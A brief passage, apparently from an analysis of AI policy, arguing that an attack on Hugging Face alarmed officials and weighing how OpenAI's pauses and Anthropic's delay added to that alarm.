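All of this followed the attack on Hugging Face, which frightened officials directly. OpenAI's pauses may have added to the alarm by showing that the company took the incident seriously, but no one can separate their effect from that of the attack. The effect of Anthropic's delay is easier to isolate, and the delay was a weaker signal, since the company said nothing had gone wrong.
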